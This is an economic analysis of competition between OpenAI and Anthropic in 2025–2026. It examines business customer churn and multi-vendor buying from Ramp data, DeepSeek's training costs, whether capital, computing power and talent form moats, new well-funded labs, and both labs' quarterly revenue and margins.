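OpenAI lost its position as the default choice for first-time business buyers in a single winter. Ramp's payment data, reported by Axios, shows that in early December 2025 OpenAI took 60% of the money these buyers spent on OpenAI and Anthropic. The split was even by early January, and about ten weeks later Anthropic was taking over 73%.

This shows how little OpenAI's fame helped it win new buyers, but it doesn't measure whether existing customers left. Suppose OpenAI has 1,000 business customers and loses 40 a month, while 100 new companies buy AI for the first time each month. If half of them choose OpenAI, it gains 50 and grows by 10. If only 27 do, it shrinks by 13, even though its existing customers leave at the same rate.

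In Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*, Kharazian found that Anthropic and OpenAI each lost about 4% of their business customers a month, and that 79% of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI. He concluded that Anthropic was growing mainly because OpenAI's customers were adding it as a second supplier. First-time buyers were not the main source of its growth in January. Losing 4% a month is still a lot. If it continued for a year and nobody returned, each lab would lose about 39% of the customers it started with.

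By May, 52% of the companies that paid either lab paid both, according to Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026). Combining that share with Ramp's adoption figures gives a rough picture of how the groups changed:

| Share of businesses in Ramp's data | January 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay OpenAI only | 20% | 9% |
| Pay both | 16% | 23% |
| Pay Anthropic only | 4% | 12% |

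The group of companies that relied only on OpenAI shrank by more than half in three months. Many probably added Anthropic and kept OpenAI, but some must have left OpenAI, since its total also fell. Ramp also reported that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI vendor. That is hard to reconcile with the low overlap between departures and arrivals in January, unless switching picked up in the spring or the figure includes companies that moved only part of their work.

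Using two suppliers lowers switching costs. A company that uses both Claude Code and Codex has already signed both contracts and completed both security reviews, and its engineers have learned both tools, so moving work from one to the other may take only a change of habit.

Anthropic's own figure for net revenue retention, which compares what a group of customers spends now with what the same group spent a year earlier, was about 900%. This doesn't show how many customers stayed, because higher spending by some can outweigh the loss of others. If ten customers each spent $10, and a year later four have left and the other six spend $150 each, the group's spending has risen from $100 to $900. Retention is 900% even though 40% of the customers have left.

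OpenAI then recovered from 32.3% of businesses in April to 39.8% in August, while Anthropic reached 43.8%, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. In the third quarter OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50%, which The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributed to new models, price cuts and agents. Anthropic's growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributed much of the slowdown to the models, since users had disliked several versions of Opus and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Anthropic's price cuts explain only a little of it. By the company's estimate they cost it about $600 million, and without them growth would have been about 52%.

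Customers were less willing to leave the two labs. Some companies made cheaper models the default for all staff in the summer, but Kharazian found that they mostly chose the labs' own, such as Anthropic's Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Only 6.4% of the businesses that paid for AI used the routing platforms through which he tracks open-weight models. A company that already pays for Claude can choose Sonnet from a menu, whereas an open-weight model may require a new supplier, another security review and someone to keep it running. The labs' cheaper models may also have been good value.

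## Do capital, computing power and talent keep rivals out, and do they bring profit?

Even if its customers could easily leave, a lab would be safe if few companies could afford to build a model they would switch to. At the end of 2024, the Chinese lab DeepSeek released V3, an open-weight model close to the best American ones, and said it cost about $5.5 million to train. The low figure gave people reason to think that many companies could afford to build such a model. Jaipuria thought it left out most of the cost, and he estimated the rest in a January 2025 post.

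### What DeepSeek V3 cost

The headline figure of $5.5 million covered only the final training run. Before such a run, researchers test many designs on smaller models and discard most. Jaipuria estimated at least $10 million to $15 million for these experiments, $15 million a year for staff, and perhaps $5 million for outputs of OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek could have used as training examples. The total is about $35 million to $40 million, roughly seven times the headline figure.

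Even $40 million is small by the industry's standards. According to Sacra, Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $107 million a day. At that rate, $40 million would last about nine hours. The comparison isn't exact, because part of Anthropic's spending goes to answering customers, but a $40 million bill wouldn't keep out a well-funded rival. If Jaipuria was right about the last item in his sum, DeepSeek also paid $5 million for some of the benefit of work that had cost OpenAI far more.

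At a conference in May 2025, Evans said DeepSeek had needed around $1.6 billion, according to Nolan (2025) in *Leading AI labs have no 'moat' except access to capital*. That is about forty times Jaipuria's estimate, probably because of the chips. Jaipuria counted only the cost of the computing used for V3, whereas a company that wants to keep releasing models has to pay the full cost of a permanent stock of chips. The cost of continuing to release models is more relevant, since a lab's premium for a model can vanish within weeks. Even so, investors now give that much money to companies that have nothing to sell.

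### Selling below cost

Labs can also use capital to win customers directly, by subsidizing their use. In March 2026 Jaipuria quoted a Forbes article about Cursor, which competes with Claude Code. The article reported that a subscriber to Anthropic's $200-a-month plan could use about $5,000 of computing, up from an earlier estimate of $2,000. Anthropic would then spend up to $25 for each dollar the subscriber paid.

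A lab with enough investors' money can cover such a gap for years. Cursor would find it hard to do the same, because it pays Anthropic's API price for every token when its users choose Claude. Subscribers get used to Claude Code, and Anthropic can hope to earn the money back later, by trimming the allowance or because computing gets cheaper.

The figures are a maximum for the heaviest users, though, and one comes from Cursor, which has an interest in making Anthropic's prices look unsustainable. Anthropic's profit depends more on average use. Suppose 100 subscribers pay $20,000 a month between them. If two of them use $5,000 of computing each and the others use $80 each, the total cost is $17,840 and Anthropic makes a profit. If ten use $5,000 each, the cost is $57,200 and Anthropic loses $37,200. The actual loss would be smaller if the estimates valued the computing at API prices, which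 presumably include a margin for Anthropic.

Subsidies like this can hurt a start-up that buys its tokens from a lab. They are much less effective against OpenAI, which can also raise money and has been just as reluctant to cut its subscribers' allowances. When both labs subsidise, customers get most of the benefit.

In January 2026, Jaipuria raised another limit on spending when he remarked that Meta was investing in AI without a cloud business. Amazon, Google and Microsoft can rent out chips that their own models don't need. Meta has to recover the cost through its own products, such as better-targeted advertising. Jaipuria didn't extend this reasoning to OpenAI and Anthropic, but it applies to them too, because they reserve huge amounts of computing power years ahead and depend mainly on demand for their own models to pay for it.

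### Is money enough to build a rival?

Evans's view is that the labs have no moat except access to capital, which leaves even the biggest open to well-funded rivals. Nolan reports him as arguing that heavy spending had produced many similar models, and that anyone with significant capital could build another. The four largest cloud companies had spent more than $200 billion on infrastructure in 2024 and planned to spend more than $300 billion in 2025. Evans expected competition to shift to the products that companies build around the models.

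By Helmer's test, capital is a barrier only against companies that can't get it. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave an expected price of $70 to $78 a share, but it sold shares at $83, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). A new lab can't raise that much, but Google can spend on a similar scale from its own profits, and SpaceX, which now owns the AI lab xAI, raised $75 billion in its own listing in June.

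*Old Moats for New Models*, by the economists Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, gives a more detailed account of what a rival needs. It uses a framework that David Teece published in 1986 to explain why inventors often fail to profit from their inventions. In Teece's framework, profit depends on whether the inventor can control the knowledge behind the invention and on who owns the other things needed to sell it, which he called complementary assets.

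They expect control of knowledge to fail. Patents and secrecy are unlikely to keep innovative rivals out for long. They expect complementary assets to be much harder to obtain, and name six:

- computing power for training
- the capacity to run models for large numbers of users
- safety and governance procedures
- influence over the benchmarks by which buyers compare models
- large stores of private training data
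- improvements that come from users' own activity

They predict that a few companies will control these assets and that newcomers will mostly build applications on top of them, much as app developers depend on Apple's and Google's phones.

Their prediction of a concentrated market has held up well so far. But if computing power is the scarce asset, it protects Google better than it protects independent labs such as Anthropic. Google designs its own chips and runs its own data centres, while Anthropic has to rent much of its capacity from others. Sacra puts Anthropic's hosting commitment to Google alone at a minimum of about $121 billion. Google also invests in Anthropic and competes with it.

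Azoulay and colleagues saw one likely way to avoid concentration, which was for a "rogue" technology giant to give models away to strengthen its other businesses. They had Meta in mind. Amazon's release of Ergo fits the description at least as well, because Amazon can earn money by renting customers the computing power to run it.

### Algorithms against computing power

The labs seem to think their knowledge is worth guarding. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". This is good evidence that Anthropic believes it knows things its rivals don't, but it gives little indication of how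 long they would need to discover them.

How much that matters depends on where progress comes from. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, attributed most of models' recent gains in ability to better algorithms. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train and that outsiders had usually guessed too high. But he also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

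A rough calculation helps reconcile the two statements. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, training a model with 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. That is 1.4% of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in a single quarter. The final training run can be a small part of a lab's bill, as Jaipuria pointed out about DeepSeek, because the lab also pays for experiments and for serving its customers.

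Computing power may matter most for finding better algorithms. A lab that can run a thousand experiments while a rival runs fifty should discover more, even if both could afford the final training run. But a discovery is much easier to copy than a data centre. Once a method leaks or someone publishes it, the rival can skip the failed experiments.

There may also be a feedback loop in which better models bring in revenue, which pays for more computing, which produces better models (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*). If the loop were strong enough to settle the contest, OpenAI should have stayed ahead of Anthropic, whose run-rate revenue at the start of 2025 was about $1 billion, less than a fifth of OpenAI's. By the end of July 2026 Anthropic's had reportedly reached $65 billion, while OpenAI's was a little over $40 billion in August. Anthropic had rich backers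 throughout, so its rise doesn't show that a poorly funded lab could do the same.

### Researchers who can leave

Jaipuria has said little about talent beyond repeating Helmer's Pixar example and counting DeepSeek's payroll. The venture firm Sequoia Capital argued that talent matters in its 2025 article *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams*. A year earlier, according to Sequoia, the cost of computing seemed to have reduced the race to five contenders. Then new labs such as Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines appeared, claiming that their people set them apart. Established labs responded with pay packages worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and occasionally more.

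Sequoia invests in such companies, so it has reason to talk up small teams. Its comparison with sports also suggests why talent can be scarce and essential without giving a lab a moat. A footballer usually signs for several years, whereas an AI researcher can leave for a competitor at almost any time. Suppose a researcher would add $50 million a year to the profits of any leading lab. If two labs bid for her, her pay will approach $50 million, and the winner will keep almost none of the gain.

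Jeff Dean's departure from Google in August 2026 shows how hard it is to keep talented people. Dean, the company's chief scientist, left after nearly 27 years to found Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. Google's chief executive reportedly met them several times to change their minds, according to 刘 (2026) in *“只失业了一秒钟”，Jeff Dean离开谷歌后首谈创业*. Dean argued that only a giant like Google could once supply the computing power for large-scale research, but a small team with enough money can now rent it. Discovery Loop raised $1.2 billion in its first funding round in December (Reuters, 2026).

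Flapping Airplanes, a San Francisco lab founded in late 2025, had no product when it raised $1 billion in October at a valuation of $6 billion. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*, reports that its founders want to train models with less data and computing power, and are rewriting the software that runs Nvidia's chips to get more out of each one. Yann LeCun's AMI Labs had raised about $1 billion in March.

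These companies are good evidence that newcomers can get money and talent, but much weaker evidence that a newcomer can displace OpenAI or Anthropic. At Anthropic's rate of spending, Discovery Loop's $1.2 billion would last eleven days. Discovery Loop and Flapping Airplanes could both succeed without taking chatbot subscribers from OpenAI. Discovery Loop plans first to automate experiments that improve its own algorithms, and later to move into chip design, biology and materials. Flapping Airplanes eventually wants to sell its technology to other companies to make their AI cheaper.

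Both newcomers still have ties to the large companies. Google has invested in Discovery Loop and will supply it with cloud computing, while Nvidia and Alphabet's venture fund have stakes in Flapping Airplanes. This is close to what Azoulay and colleagues predicted, except that the newcomers are doing basic research as well as building applications. They may affect competition most through algorithms. If Flapping Airplanes found a method for training an equally good model with a tenth of the computing power, and sold that method to everyone, the largest labs would lose part of the advantage they have paid for.

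### Large sales and small profits

OpenAI and Anthropic take most of the money that customers spend on AI. You and Bye put their combined run-rate revenue at $105 billion in August 2026, and cite an estimate of $175 billion for the whole generative AI market in June. That suggests a share of about 60%, or somewhat less, since the market had two more months to grow by August. Every other specialised model developer, including the Chinese labs and France's Mistral, had a run-rate below $1 billion when last counted, in late 2025 or 2026.

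The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion* reports that the two labs earn 89% of the revenue of 34 leading AI start-ups. That figure leaves out Google and other established companies, so it overstates the two labs' share of the market. According to the article, investors such as Sequoia take the numbers as proof that model makers capture most of the value in AI. This would count against Jaipuria's hope that applications keep a good part of it. But revenue is a poor measure of value captured, because a few companies can dominate a market even as their products become interchangeable and earn little profit.

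Suppose customers spend $100 billion a year on AI models and two labs take $45 billion each. If each lab spends $44 billion on chips, training and staff, it earns $1 billion, or about 2% of sales. Now suppose their products were different enough for each lab to charge 20% more without losing any customers. With the same costs, each would earn $10 billion on sales of $54 billion. In Helmer's equation, *s* is large in both cases, and only *m* has changed.

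The results for 2026 look more like the first case, and OpenAI's are far worse. Anthropic's figures in the table come from its public filing, as reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Sacra and Nolan, 2026). OpenAI doesn't publish accounts, so its figures come from press reports collected in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026).

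| 2026 | Anthropic, Q2 | Anthropic, Q3 | OpenAI, Q2 | OpenAI, Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6bn | $17.0bn | $6.7bn | $10.0bn |
| Operating result | +$0.97bn | −$0.57bn | not public | not public |
| Adjusted operating result | about +$2.2bn | about +$2.5bn | −$10.1bn | −$10.9bn |
| Adjusted margin | 19% | 15% | −150% | −109% |

On the adjusted figures, Anthropic and OpenAI together lost about $8.4 billion in the third quarter on sales of $27 billion. The two labs' results are only roughly comparable, because Anthropic counts the full price of what it sells through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales, and they may adjust their results differently.

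Anthropic's adjusted profit also makes the company look slightly more profitable than it is. It excludes charitable donations, which are arguably a special case, but also the shares given to employees. If labs compete for scarce researchers, those researchers' pay is a real cost of competing, whether it comes in cash or in shares. On the other hand, Anthropic's reported net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months is less alarming than it looks, because $94 billion of it came from revaluing convertible notes and similar financing. Convertible notes are loans that lenders can exchange for shares, so their recorded cost rises with the company's value. Anthropic's operating loss was $1.26 billion, and its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used.

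Jaipuria named OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that draw power from scale, so their costs should fall relative to sales as they grow. OpenAI's adjusted costs fell from about $2.50 to about $2.09 for each dollar of revenue, but Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs rose from 48 cents to 58 cents. Anthropic blamed the fall in its margin mainly on $5 billion of computing bought at short notice and at high prices. Much of the gain from Anthropic's growth that quarter went to the owners of chips, as one would expect if computing power is the scarce asset.

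The labs may still be selling above cost. A lab can profit from the model it sells today and spend all of that profit on training the next one. Sacra cautions that the published figures don't reveal Anthropic's gross margin, which would subtract only the cost of serving customers from revenue. But if a lab must keep training to hold its customers, it can't pay the profit from today's model to shareholders.

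Anthropic hopes to bring its costs down with long contracts for computing power. It had committed to spend about $895 billion, roughly half of it before 2031. Almost $70 billion falls due in the twelve months from the end of September, slightly more than a year of revenue at the third quarter's pace. Such contracts shut out smaller rivals, because few companies could sign them and the capacity they reserve isn't available to anyone else. But Anthropic must pay whether or not customers come. If demand falls short, the contracts would push the large labs to undercut each other, because a lab that has already paid for its chips gains from any sale that covers the extra cost of running them.
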